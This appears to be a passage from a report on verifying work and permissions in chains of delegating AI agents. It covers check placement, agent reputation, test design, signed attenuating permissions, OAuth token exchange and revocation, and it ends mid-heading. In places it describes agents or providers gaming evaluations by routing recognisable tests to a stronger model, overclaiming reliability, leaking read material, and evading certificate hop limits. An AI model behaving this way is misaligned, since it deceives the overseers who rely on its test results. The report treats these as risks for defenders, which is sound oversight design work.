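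Two failures in a row drew a larger share of checks to the partner than two spread apart. After the partner failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet directed 57 per cent of its checks at that partner. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24 per cent, even though the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. The total number of checks hardly differed between the two schedules, so clustering mainly affected which agent the models checked. If agents in a delegation chain behave this way, a short outage at C could damage its standing for longer than the same number of mistakes scattered over a month, even with the same overall success rate.

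Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never stopped checking, got the lowest score in every scenario. In the games with partner failures, its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Of the deaths among Gemini's agents, 99 per cent came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. Constant checking did not protect agents in this game. But the rules charge for every check and punish delay, and an agent's score is the number of coins it has left. A buyer who can wait a day for a contract review faces a very different trade-off.

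The scores also don't show that learning to trust improves performance. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than both Claude models, although it reduced its checking much less. It had checked little from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a reliable partner, but in four of the five scenarios with failures it came second to last, ahead of only Flash.

The agents in the game were direct partners in a team. Each learned from its own experience, and none recommended another, whereas the buyer would stop checking C because of something B had seen. The players also discovered errors fairly quickly, when two agents disagreed about an answer or when a wrong password killed somebody. A misread indemnity clause might cause no visible trouble for years, so C could keep a reputation it no longer deserved.

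### When the party that checks can pass on the loss

Chen's agents bore the consequences of trusting a wrong answer. In many delegation chains, the party that should check can pass the loss on to somebody else. American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis are a well-studied example. A lender assessed a borrower and then often sold the loan to be bundled into securities. If the borrower defaulted, investors who had never met the borrower lost money.

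Keys and colleagues' 2010 paper *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* tested whether being able to resell loans made lenders careless. By a rule of thumb in the subprime market, loans were easier to resell if the borrower's credit score was 620 or more. A borrower with a score of 621 is about as risky as one with 619, or slightly less so. Yet among resold loans, those just above the line defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often than those just below it. The effect appeared only where the lender's own judgement of the borrower mattered, as it does when a loan has little paperwork. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened less carefully when they expected to resell a loan.

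Bubb and Kaufman disputed this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They argued that lenders adopted the 620 line because of underwriting guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. The guidelines called for a closer look at applicants below 620. A lender following them would screen those applicants more carefully even if it meant to keep every loan, so loans just below the line would default less often than loans just above it. The jump in defaults at 620 would still show that screening changed there, but not that resale was the cause.

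The objection is strong because Keys and colleagues' argument depends on the 620 cutoff affecting screening only through resale. The jump at 620 therefore can't show whether resale did harm. In both accounts, a score cutoff changed how carefully somebody checked loans, and riskier ones got through just above it. The same could happen to a buyer who accepts work unchecked from any agent that scores 0.75 or more. If everyone in the chain uses that cutoff, agents just above it will get the least scrutiny relative to their risk.

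A delegator can test for the resale problem more directly. B probably uses C for some work where errors harm B and for other work where they harm a client. A could compare C's error rates, and how often B caught the errors, on similar contracts of both types. If B catches most of the errors that would harm B but few of those that would harm a client, its record on its own work is a poor guide to how it will handle A's.

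### When an honest claim pays

B's incentives also affect what it says about itself before anyone hires it. Mittal formalizes the lemons argument with two types of provider, reliable and unreliable. Callers pay more, or send more work, to a provider they believe to be reliable. The gain from overclaiming, *g*, is how much more a reliable provider earns than an unreliable one when callers know which is which.

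When providers can make claims for free and nobody checks them, an unreliable provider can copy any wording that callers take as a sign of quality. As a result, no provider in the model pays to become reliable.

A test changes this if it is harder for an unreliable provider to pass than for a reliable one. In Mittal's model, passing costs a reliable provider *c_H* and an unreliable one *c_H + c*, where *c* is the extra cost of faking competence. Honest claims can survive if two conditions hold.

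- *c_H* ≤ *g*, so that a reliable provider finds the test worth taking.
- *c_H* + *c* > *g*, so that an unreliable provider loses money by passing itself off as reliable.

Mittal summarizes this as *c* > *g*, which is exact only when the test costs reliable providers nothing. More generally, the total cost of sustaining an overclaim must exceed the gain from it.

For example, suppose a reputation for reliability is worth €800 a month to a contract reader, and a reliable reader can pass the test for €100. To deter fakes, passing must cost an unreliable reader at least €700 more than that. A reliable reader keeps €700 of the premium, so a provider will pay up to €700 a month to become reliable. If the test instead costs reliable readers €750, an extra €60 is enough to deter fakes, but a reliable reader keeps only €50, which gives providers little reason to improve. An expensive test can therefore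 prevent false claims of reliability and still leave the market with few reliable readers.

Losing future business can be part of the extra cost of overclaiming. Mittal estimates what an overclaimer stands to lose as roughly *pgδ* / (1 − *δ*), where *p* is the chance of detection in each period, *g* is one period's gain, and *δ* is how much a provider values the next period's income relative to this one's. If *δ* is 0.95, the loss exceeds one period's gain once the chance of detection is above about 5 per cent. If *δ* is 0.5, the loss can't exceed the gain even when detection is certain. A provider that can abandon its name and register again has little future income at stake. Song and Barber make the same point about platforms where users can create several identities.

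The model shows that honest claims can survive, but not that they will, because a market in which callers ignore the test can also be stable. Mittal's simulation matches the proofs' predictions, but it uses invented reliabilities and no language models. A deeper problem is the model's assumption that providers know whether they are reliable. Mittal worries mainly about agents that sincerely believe wrong answers, and their providers may be just as mistaken. Penalties for lying won't deter a provider that doesn't know its claim is false, but a test still helps because the provider learns something from failing it.

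### Tests a delegator can run

The most direct test is to give an agent a task with a known answer before trusting it with a real one. Mittal estimates that this takes one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task. But a single task is very weak evidence, since an agent that is right 55 per cent of the time will usually pass it.

Ten tasks are much better for exposing a gross overclaim. With a pass mark of eight, an agent with 92 per cent accuracy passes about 96 per cent of the time, while one with 55 per cent accuracy passes only about 10 per cent of the time. But ten tasks are too few to choose between two fairly good agents. An agent with 85 per cent accuracy still passes 82 per cent of the time, and telling it apart from the 92 per cent agent with reasonable confidence takes well over a hundred tasks.

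The tasks must also look like real work, because if B can recognise a test, it can send only that job to a better model. A could take contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed, change the names and amounts, and mix them with live jobs. It should include the cases that matter most, such as an indemnity that depends on an annex, because a high score on simple purchase orders is weak evidence that B handles those cases well.

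This method can also test referral trust. A could measure the quality of five helpers in advance, offer them to B without revealing the results, and see whom B picks for different jobs. If B keeps choosing the cheapest helper regardless of quality, A has found a flaw that it could not have found by checking any number of B's own contract readings. A would need to see many such choices, because B would pick the best of the five a fifth of the time even when choosing at random.

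Testing every agent this way is expensive, so it makes sense for delegators to share the work. Mittal proposes that independent evaluators test agents and enter signed, reproducible results in a public log that nobody can rewrite. The proposal is modeled on Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity so that others can spot bad ones. Evaluators could also post a bond, which would go to a harmed caller if a repeat of the test showed that the result was inflated. A delegator who trusts no evaluator can still run its own tests, so a corrupt evaluator only adds to that delegator's costs.

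Repeating a test catches invented results but not an evaluator that chose easy questions, and Mittal concedes that collusion can benefit those involved until callers have seen enough bad outcomes. A provider can also train its agent on public tests. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but also stops outsiders from repeating the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of questions after use and write a new set for the next round. Each result must also be labeled with the exact version of the agent and expire when the provider changes the agent.

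The last test applies to anyone who vouches for an agent, whether an evaluator or B itself. Mittal suggests that callers compare an evaluator's predictions with later results and give less weight to one that regularly overestimates. To test B this way, A would ask B before each job for the probability that C's answer will be right, then check the answer against the contracts. Suppose B says 0.9 for each of 50 jobs and 38 answers turn out right. If B's forecasts were accurate, 38 or fewer would be right only about once in 300 such sets of jobs.

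A must choose at random which jobs to check. If it checks only when B expresses doubt, it never tests B's confident forecasts, which are the ones it relies on most. A recommender that forecasts 0.85 for every agent may also be right on average while giving A no help in choosing between them. One remedy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and a lower score is better. If half the agents are right 95 per cent of the time and half 75 per cent, a recommender that forecasts each agent's true rate will average 0.1175, while one that always forecasts 0.85 will average 0.1275. The gap is small, so A needs many outcomes to detect it.

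The buyer can score reputation formulas in the same way. From B's record of 16 good results and 2 bad, subjective logic gave C an expected value of 0.72, and the evidence-based version gave 0.83. If C then gets 160 of 200 jobs right, the second forecast was closer. One agent isn't enough to show which formula is better in general, but a few hundred agents recommended over one, two and three links could be. Sorting the errors by number of links would also show whether second-hand trust becomes less reliable with distance, and by how much. If agents recommended over three links do as well as those recommended over one, discounting trust at every hop leads the buyer to run unnecessary checks.

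## Deciding where and when to verify again

Even a well-tested agent makes mistakes, so the buyer also has to decide where in the chain someone should check the work itself. Singh and Pawar provide the most direct evidence on this. They ran the Gemini version of their financial chain in three ways, planting the same 346 false figures each time. With no checks, 60.7 per cent of the false figures survived into the final report. One check after the last agent reduced this to 58.4 per cent, and a check at every handoff reduced it to 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

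### What the placement experiment compared

The same program ran every check. It compared the numbers in an agent's output with reference values and flagged any that differed by more than 2 per cent. Between agents, it marked the wrong number and passed the correction to the next agent. After the last agent, it could only record the error, because no agent remained to use a correction. The end check therefore could not lower the survival rate, and the 2.3-point difference between the chain with an end check and the unchecked chain is almost certainly variation between runs.

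So the experiment compares correcting errors early with not correcting them at all. A fair test of where to put the check would let the end check send the report back with the right number, and would count the extra work as well as the errors that remain. The end check might then do fairly well on the figures, since most are still recognisable in the final text. It would do worse on conclusions that rest on a figure the Writer left out.

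The results also give reason not to rely on several checks of the same kind. The three checks between agents caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the false figures. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught 89.4 per cent, but they caught 76.9 per cent. The first check missed about 85 figures, and the other two caught only about five of those, compared with the 48 expected if the misses were independent.

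Detection gets worse along the chain, but much less steeply than Singh and Pawar's model implies. They take the falling rates to mean that errors become almost impossible to recover, with 89.3 per cent escaping the last check. But each rate is a share of all 346 figures, and only 24.6 per cent of those were still in the Writer's prose when the last check ran. That check therefore caught about 43 per cent of the figures it could have caught, compared with 78 and 74 per cent for the first two checks.

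The paper also claims that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. This is plausible, but no run tested the first check alone. That check flagged three quarters of the false figures, but 70.2 per cent of them still appeared in the Analyst's output, and the large drop came one agent later. The Analyst may have quoted rejected numbers beside the corrections, or ignored some corrections that the second check then repeated.

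Checking at every handoff left gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the wrong number was removed but the right one never reached the report. The reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for the end check. The grader didn't know the true figures, so it could penalise a gap but couldn't reward accuracy. The number of reports with no false figures rose from 28 to 96 out of 140, which seems well worth the half-point drop in consistency. As with other handoff fields, having software copy in the correct value might avoid the gaps.

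### How far apart to put the checks

Those checks took about 0.9 seconds in total, so there was little reason to limit them. A check that involves rereading a contract takes much longer, and the buyer may not want one at every hop.

Suppose each hop goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. After every *k* hops comes a checkpoint with a perfect check, which costs as much as *c* hops of work. If the check finds a mistake, the agents redo all *k* hops and the check runs again. A stretch of *k* hops contains no mistake with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ, so it takes 1/(1 − *e*)ᵏ attempts on average. Each attempt costs *k* + *c*. Dividing by *k* gives the cost per hop:

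(*k* + *c*) / (*k*(1 − *e*)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 5 per cent and a check that costs two hops of work, the results are as follows.

| Hops between checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hop | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 3.07 |

The best interval is five hops. Checking every hop wastes effort on checks, and checking every 20 hops wastes it on redoing work. Any interval from four to eight hops takes at most about 4 per cent more effort than the minimum, so a rough estimate of *e* is good enough.

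Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same cost and solve for the best interval exactly. Writing β for −ln(1 − *e*), it is

*k*\* = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*)

which gives 5.3 in this example. When errors are rare and the check isn't too expensive, the answer is close to √(*c*/*e*). This is the square-root law that J. W. Young found for how often a long computing job should save its progress. It means that a check four times as expensive should come about half as often.

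Zhao and colleagues tested the law on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. The model got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong, and without checks it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. They then assumed that a perfect check takes as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps. The law predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would take the least total work, and the measurements agreed each time. On another 100 chains, with a check assumed to take slightly less work than one step, checking every four steps took the least work of the policies that kept failures below 10 per cent. One chain failed, and the total work matched the forecast.

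The test confirms the arithmetic, but a delegation chain is a harder case. The checking program could compute the right answer itself, which no program can do for an indemnity clause. One model did all the steps, so there were no handoffs. Even on this uniform task, the chance of a wrong answer varied sharply along the chain, contrary to the assumption of a constant *e*.

The law also depends on a check taking the same effort however many hops it covers. If checking ten hops takes ten times as much effort as checking one, waiting saves nothing, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best interval is then a single hop. Most real checks fall between these two cases. A lawyer, for example, has to read the contract once however many clauses are in question, but needs more time for each clause.

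The contract review has only three hops, each with an error rate of 15 per cent. If a check takes as much work as two hops, checking once at the end requires an average of 2.71 units of work per hop, including rework, where one unit is the work of doing a hop once. Checking every hop requires 3.53 units. If a short program can do the check by looking up clause numbers, with a fifth of the work of a hop, checking every hop requires 1.41 units and checking once requires 1.74. So the buyer might run the program at every handoff and have the lawyer check at the end.

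Using both kinds of check can work better than using either alone. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent error rate, suppose every hop also runs a program that takes a tenth of the effort of a hop and catches 80 per cent of errors. The error rate of accepted work drops to about 1 per cent. The more demanding check then needs to run only every 12 hops, and the total effort per hop falls from 1.81 to 1.49.

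These figures, like the earlier ones for retries, assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. After a second failure, changing the agent or the instructions makes more sense than retrying again.

### Checks that miss errors

A check that sometimes rejects correct work increases the total effort by the same proportion whatever the interval between checks, so the best interval doesn't change. If a check misses errors, wrong results reach the end of the chain, and the best interval then depends on how much harm a wrong result does.

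Consider a chain of 20 hops with the same 5 per cent error rate, where each check takes as much work as two hops and a wrong final result costs the originator 100 hops of work. Assume that an error missed by one check is missed by all later checks, which is close to what happened in the placement experiment. The table gives the total expected cost, measured in hops of work, for three kinds of check. The third catches 90 per cent of errors made in the latest hop, but its catch rate falls by a relative 15 per cent with each further hop. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by roughly that much over each of the first two hops in the financial chain.

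| Hops between checks | Cost with a perfect check | Cost if it catches 90% of all errors | Cost if it catches fewer old errors | Right results in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 90% |
| 2 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 60.1 | 83% |
| 4 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 61.9 | 73% |
| 5 | 36.2 | 46.0 | 64.7 | 68% |
| 10 | 40.1 | 49.7 | 75.9 | 53% |

If each check catches 90 per cent of errors regardless of their age, the best interval in the table is still five hops. These checks miss nearly the same number of errors at any spacing, so an originator gains by moving to four hops only if a wrong result is worse than losing about 360 hops of work. But if errors get harder to find as they age, the best interval falls from five hops to two.

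In practice, errors become harder to find mainly when an agent changes the form of the information, rather than at a constant rate, so Singh and Pawar recommend checking immediately before such a step. They also recommend checking where the outputs of parallel agents are combined, and before anything goes into a memory that later agents will read. In the contract review, the best place for a single extra check would be B's list, before A turns it into paragraphs.

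### Which steps to check first

A mistake does more harm at some steps than at others, which the spacing law does not account for. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured this harm by damaging one step at a time in over 100 workflows and recording how much worse the final answer became. The damage consisted of altering the step's instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output.

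Damage to the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct it. Damage to the first step did the second most, since a misreading of the request can affect every step that follows. Damage to the steps in between did less harm, although the harm grew with the number of inputs a step had to combine. The number of later steps that used a result made little difference. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first step, then the others, starting with those that combine the most inputs, until the budget runs out. For the same budget, this order produced more accurate answers than random or evenly spaced checks.

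The last check added almost nothing in the placement experiment because Singh and Pawar planted every false figure in the first agent's output, so there were no new errors for the last check to find. But in a real chain, A can also misstate a correct list while writing the review, and only a check of the finished review would catch that. The buyer should check the review first, then A's instructions to B, and then B's list, which combines B's reading with C's.

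The most expensive checking methods in *Sherlock*, such as having several models debate an answer, cost up to 53 times as much as the work they checked and took up to 29 times as long, and some made the answers less accurate. Small models from 2024 did the work, so the size of these effects is probably out of date. The ordering of steps seems more likely to hold, because it depends on whether anyone later in the chain can repair a mistake.

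Ro and colleagues also reduced waiting time by letting the next agents continue while a check runs. If the check fails, the system discards what those agents did. This cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22 to 49 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The expected waste is the probability of failure times the work done during the check. If three checks in ten lead to a correction and the agents complete two hops during each check, the average waste is 0.6 hops per check.

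Running ahead of a check gives up its protection, so it is suitable only for work that the system can discard. A can start drafting the review while somebody checks B's list, but if A emails the supplier in the meantime, the email can't be undone.

### When the checker is a person

A person who finds a mistake can keep the work that came before it. In *When Should Users Check?*, a study of eight people supervising agents, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that most participants looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first bad one. They then told the agent what to change and waited for it to redo everything from there.

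Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a scheduling method. For each point in a task, it calculates the expected time to finish if the next check comes after one more step, after two, and so on. It starts at the last step and works backwards, so the best schedule for the rest of the task is always known. Unlike the spacing law, the method allows steps to have different error rates and durations.

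Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5 per cent, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds. People saved about 29 per cent of their time when the agent's mistake came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but lost 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each check was 38 per cent quicker because there was less to look through. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

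The study is good evidence against leaving all checking to the end, but weaker evidence for this particular schedule, because no participant tried checking at every step or at regular intervals. The method also assumes that people notice every error they look at. In the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

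The study also didn't measure approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without looking when there are too many. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and six of every seven tasks contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to pay attention. Someone who supervises agents that are right 99 per cent of the time will see a mistake in only about one request in a hundred. Tomašev and colleagues warn that long reasoning records and constant switching between tasks make people worse at spotting errors, but they don't estimate by how much.

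Even without fatigue, people can catch fewer mistakes when they get too many requests to check. Suppose the head of legal has time to review six clauses properly each day, and the chain sends 30, two of which contain a serious mistake. If nothing marks the risky clauses, each mistake has a one-in-five chance of a proper review, so the head of legal catches an average of 0.4 a day. If a crude filter sends only six clauses, including one of the two with mistakes, the average rises to one a day, even though the filter misses the other mistake.

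The spacing law gives a similar answer if the cost of a check includes the person's time. If human approval costs as much as 20 hops of an agent's work, the best interval is about 12 hops at an error rate of 5 per cent and about 36 hops at 1 per cent. An organisation can also measure fatigue directly by adding a few known mistakes to the approval queue and checking whether people catch a smaller share of them on busy days.

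### When the check itself stops working

Software checks can also deteriorate without any sign in the chain. For example, a program that looks up clause numbers might depend on the same document reader as C. If an update makes the reader drop footnotes, C will miss an exception in a footnote, and the program will report that nothing is missing.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, work out the consequences in a simple model. Each step introduces a new error with probability *g*. If its input is already wrong, a check catches that with probability ρ, and otherwise the error carries over. In a long chain, the share of wrong work settles at

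*g* / (*g* + ρ − *g*ρ)

With *g* at 5 per cent and a check that catches 80 per cent of inherited errors, about 6 per cent of the work is wrong. If the check catches only 20 per cent, 21 per cent of the work is wrong. With no check, all the work is eventually wrong. Even a perfect check leaves 5 per cent wrong, because in this model it examines only what a step receives, not what the step adds.

It is harder to decide when to stop relying on a simple check that may have degraded. Anand and Singh assume that the delegator sees an unreliable warning signal and uses it to update the probability that the check has degraded. The delegator should switch to a more robust check once the extra errors caught would waste more work than the switch adds. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are wrong, an uncaught error wastes 50 hops of work, and the robust check catches 90 per cent of inherited errors but takes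 two more hops than the simple one. If the simple check catches 80 per cent when working properly and 20 per cent when degraded, the delegator should switch when the probability of degradation passes about 54 per cent.

If the robust check costs more than the errors it would prevent, the cheapest choice in the model can be to stop checking altogether. But the model leaves out the option of pausing the work, which a buyer about to sign a contract would probably prefer. It also assumes that checks don't affect later errors, although people usually check a handoff to keep errors out of the next one. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations built on the same assumptions, so the thresholds are at most a starting point.

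A more sensitive warning signal reveals a broken check sooner. In the simulations, a signal that fired 30 per cent of the time when the check was broken took about five steps to reveal the problem, while one that fired 99 per cent of the time took about one. A delegator can create its own signal by regularly giving the check work with known errors. It should send that work through the same tools as real jobs, or it will miss faults like the one in the document reader.

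### Events that call for a fresh check

Checking at regular intervals works for routine errors, but some events change the risk suddenly. An extra check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents on average exceeds the effort it takes. That average is the chance that the work is wrong, times the share of errors the check catches, times the loss that catching an error would prevent. Suppose 9 per cent of finished reviews contain a mistake and a final check catches 80 per cent of them. If sending a wrong review to the supplier would create 200 hops of extra work, the check saves 14.4 hops on average. If the review is only a draft, and a mistake takes ten hops to fix later, it saves 0.7. A check that takes two hops is worth running in the first case but not the second.

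A mistake causes a greater loss when the work passes to another organisation, because it becomes harder to trace and undo. B can correct its handoff in seconds before sending it to C's company. Afterwards, B may have to pay for a second job and can't inspect C's tools or model to find out what went wrong.

After a model update, previous test results may no longer hold. The delegator should run the same known jobs through both versions and look at the answers that changed, because a new version can have a better average score and still be worse at one kind of work, such as indemnities.

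Since providers don't always announce updates, test results also need an expiry date. Suppose B's provider replaces the model every 90 days on average, at random times. A test result that is 30 days old then has a 72 per cent chance of still describing the current model, and one that is 90 days old has a 37 per cent chance. To keep the chance above 90 per cent, A would have to test B again about every nine days. The 90-day average is an assumption, which A could replace with a figure from the provider's release history. Facts about the task can also go out of date, but they are usually easier to recheck. For example, a program can confirm that annex B is still at version 3 just before anyone relies on it.

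Falling reputation is the easiest trigger to overuse. If B is right 85 per cent of the time, it will by chance get six or more jobs wrong in about one of every 15 sets of 20, and eight or more wrong in only about one of every 170. Tomašev and colleagues worry that one failure could set off a cascade of reassignments, or that a task could bounce between agents that are barely good enough. They suggest waiting periods before a task can move again, reputation scores that change more slowly, and fees that rise with frequent reassignment.

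| Trigger | What to check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | The exact text or payment about to go out, and any approval it needs | Stop and ask a named person |
| Change of organisation | The handoff before it leaves, and the answer when it comes back | Correct it before it goes further, or use another agent |
| Model update | The same known jobs on the old and new versions | Keep the old version, or check all work from the new one |
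| Expired evidence | Document versions and approvals just before use; the agent's ability after a set period | Get the current document, or treat the agent as untested |
| Falling reputation | A random sample of recent work, large enough to rule out bad luck | Check every job, then move the work if errors continue |
| Missed test errors | The check itself, using work with known mistakes | Switch to a check that uses different tools |

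Only the first row needs a person by default. Tomašev and colleagues similarly let the system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but require it to stop or call a human if the task is critical and its effects are irreversible. The buyer might therefore get only one message from the chain, just before the review goes to the supplier, with the disputed clause and the relevant page of the annex attached.

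## Checking permissions and tracing actions through the chain

All the checks so far examine work. The firm's file server must instead decide whether to let C, an agent from a company it has never dealt with, open annex B. Only B can vouch for C, but B may be careless or hijacked. The server therefore needs a way to check C's permission without relying on B's word.

### A permission that can only shrink

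One solution is a chain of signed statements. Each party signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. The buyer signs a statement giving A a permission, A signs one giving B part of it, and B does the same for C. Each statement includes the recipient's public key, so the server only needs the buyer's public key in advance.

| Signed by | Given to | Permission | Valid until | Further hops allowed |
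|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A | Read the contract folder | Friday, 17:00 | 2 |
| A | B | Read the supply contract and its annexes | Thursday, 17:00 | 1 |
| B | C | Read annex B | Thursday, 12:00 | 0 |

C sends all three statements to the server with a request that C has signed itself. The server then checks four things.

1. The buyer signed the first statement, and the signer of each later one is the agent named in the one before.
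2. No statement grants more files, more time or more hops than the one before it allows.
3. C's key signed the request, so the sender isn't somebody who copied the statements.
4. None of the statements has expired, and nobody has revoked one.

If B gives C permission to read the whole folder, the server rejects C's request even though B's signature is valid, because A never gave B access to the whole folder. B can narrow the permission or withhold it, but can't widen it. The same checks work after thirty hops, though they take longer.

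The server can enforce only one of the two parts of attenuation. It can check that C holds no more permission than B does, but not whether C needs everything it holds. If B copies its own permission into C's statement, all four checks pass. The buyer can look for unneeded access afterwards by comparing what each agent could open with what it did open. If C had access to 12 files and read one, B probably gave it too much, although B may not have known which annex C would need.

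The server is also limited to comparing terms that software can process, such as files, dates and amounts. It can't enforce a term like "only for this review". It can keep C out of other contracts, but it can't stop C from reading annex B and pasting the text into a message to a competitor. Similarly, the hop limit stops C from passing on its permission but not what it has read.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, designs certificates of this kind for AI agents. The certificates also limit which models an agent may run on, how often it may act and how sensitive the credentials it uses may be. These limits can stay the same or tighten at each hop, while the number of further hops allowed must fall. Unlike a numeric trust ceiling, none of these limits depends on how well an agent has worked in the past.

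Zhou's certificates also contain a hash of the agent's tool list, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the list does. An agent that installs a web browser after certification no longer matches its certificate and loses access until somebody authorises it again. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a provider can change a tool's code without changing the fingerprint. Companies may also be reluctant to show one another their tool lists. A more complex type of signature lets an agent prove that its certificate meets a condition without revealing the rest, but raises verification time from about 0.1 to 14 milliseconds.

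### Web certificates and tokens that only narrow

The web already uses a hop limit. Websites prove their identity with X.509 certificates, which form chains because one certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for keys) can certify another. Mozilla's source file *pkix_pl_basicconstraints.h* defines the path-length limit as the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow an authority's own in the chain, not counting self-issued ones. An authority with a limit of zero can therefore certify websites but not other authorities.

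A certificate is self-issued if its issuer and holder have the same name, and self-issued certificates don't count toward the path length limit. *path length constraint* (blaufish, 2025) warns that this exception provides a way around the limit. For example, an authority with a limit of zero could issue a second certificate in its own name for a key that somebody else controls, and that person could then issue certificates too. A hop limit for agents should therefore count keys instead of names.

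A delegation chain needs limits on both its length and its permissions, because a short chain can still pass on broad permissions. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for X.509 certificates, restricts what an authority may certify through fields that are separate from the path length limit, such as name constraints.

A capability token combines the permission and the proof of it, so whoever holds the token can use it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) mentions Macaroons, a 2014 design, as a type of token that lets holders add restrictions. The file server creates the token and uses a secret key to calculate a code from its text. To add a restriction such as "annex B only", B uses the current code as the key for calculating a new one. B then gives C the new code but not the old one.

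C can add more restrictions, but it can't remove B's, because that would require the old code, which C can't work out from the new one. The server knows the original key, so it can recalculate every code and check every restriction. B can therefore narrow a token without contacting anybody. But the codes don't identify who added a restriction, so the basic design is good for limiting access but poor for tracing it.

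### What earlier agents count for in OAuth

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to an account through a token instead of a password. An extension, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets an agent send a token it has received to an authorisation server and get back one that works with the next service. In the contract review, C's token would name the buyer as the person C acts for, and an "act" field would name C as the current actor. Inside that field, the token can list B as the previous actor, with A nested inside B's entry.

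The token can therefore contain the entire path, but the standard requires the service receiving it to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the firm bans B on Monday, the file server can't reject C's token just because B appears in its history.

The authorisation server has to enforce the ban by refusing to issue the token. It can also check a "may_act" field, which names a party allowed to act for the buyer. The standard suggests restricting the scope and lifetime of tokens but doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. So the buyer has to trust the authorisation server instead of trusting A and B to pass on the right permission. That is reasonable within one company, but it gets harder when A, B and C belong to companies with their own servers.

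Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make the path more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways of preserving and validating the path, including versions that disclose all of it, some of it, or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that different kinds of token describe actors in the same way. Under this profile, a token can keep the keys of earlier actors as history, but the service enforces only the key of the agent presenting the token (McGuinness, *standardize act across assertion grants and jwt access tokens*). Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which aren't standards.

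### Taking a permission back

Suppose B's company reports a break-in at 10:00 on Thursday, and A revokes its statement to B. C's statement still has B's genuine signature and doesn't expire until noon, so a server that checks only C's statement would let C in. The server has to check every statement in the chain. The procedure Zhou outlines checks whether the requesting agent's certificate has been revoked, so revoking B would stop C only if whoever answers that check also treats everything issued under B as revoked.

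OAuth token exchange doesn't guarantee this either. Under the standard, each exchange is a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the old token may or may not cancel the new one, depending on how the companies configure their systems. The buyer should ask whether it does before relying on a chain of exchanged tokens.

Revocation also takes time to reach the file server. If the server checks the status of every statement each time an agent uses it, C loses access at its next request. If the server downloads a list of revoked statements once an hour, C could keep its access for up to an hour, or 30 minutes on average. Short-lived tokens reduce the need for such lists, because the authorisation server can stop renewing them. The token in one of the OAuth standard's examples lasts 60 seconds. But C would need about 60 of those for an hour's work,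 and an outage at the authorisation server would stop C almost immediately. Someone also has to decide in advance whether the file server should refuse access when it can't check whether a statement is still valid, and refusing is safer for a confidential contract.

After the break-in, A can give another agent a new statement and continue, because the buyer's statement to A is still valid. Revocation can't retrieve the text that C has already read, and it doesn't make C's earlier actions unauthorised. If C opened the annex at 09:50, it had permission, but an auditor would need reliable times for both the access and the revocation to establish that.

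### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025). They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, so that one token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, signed token sets out what the agent may do for the user. They also propose translating ordinary instructions, such as "review the contract but don't contact the supplier", into rules that software can enforce and people can inspect.

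Linking the agent's permission to an identified user gives a service better evidence than the agent's claim to be acting for somebody. But translating the buyer's wishes into a rule is a weak point, because a signature can protect a rule that misstates what the buyer wanted. Donno and colleagues rate the design's support for chains with several hops as only partial. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, add that the design covers the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards.

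### A test with four parties

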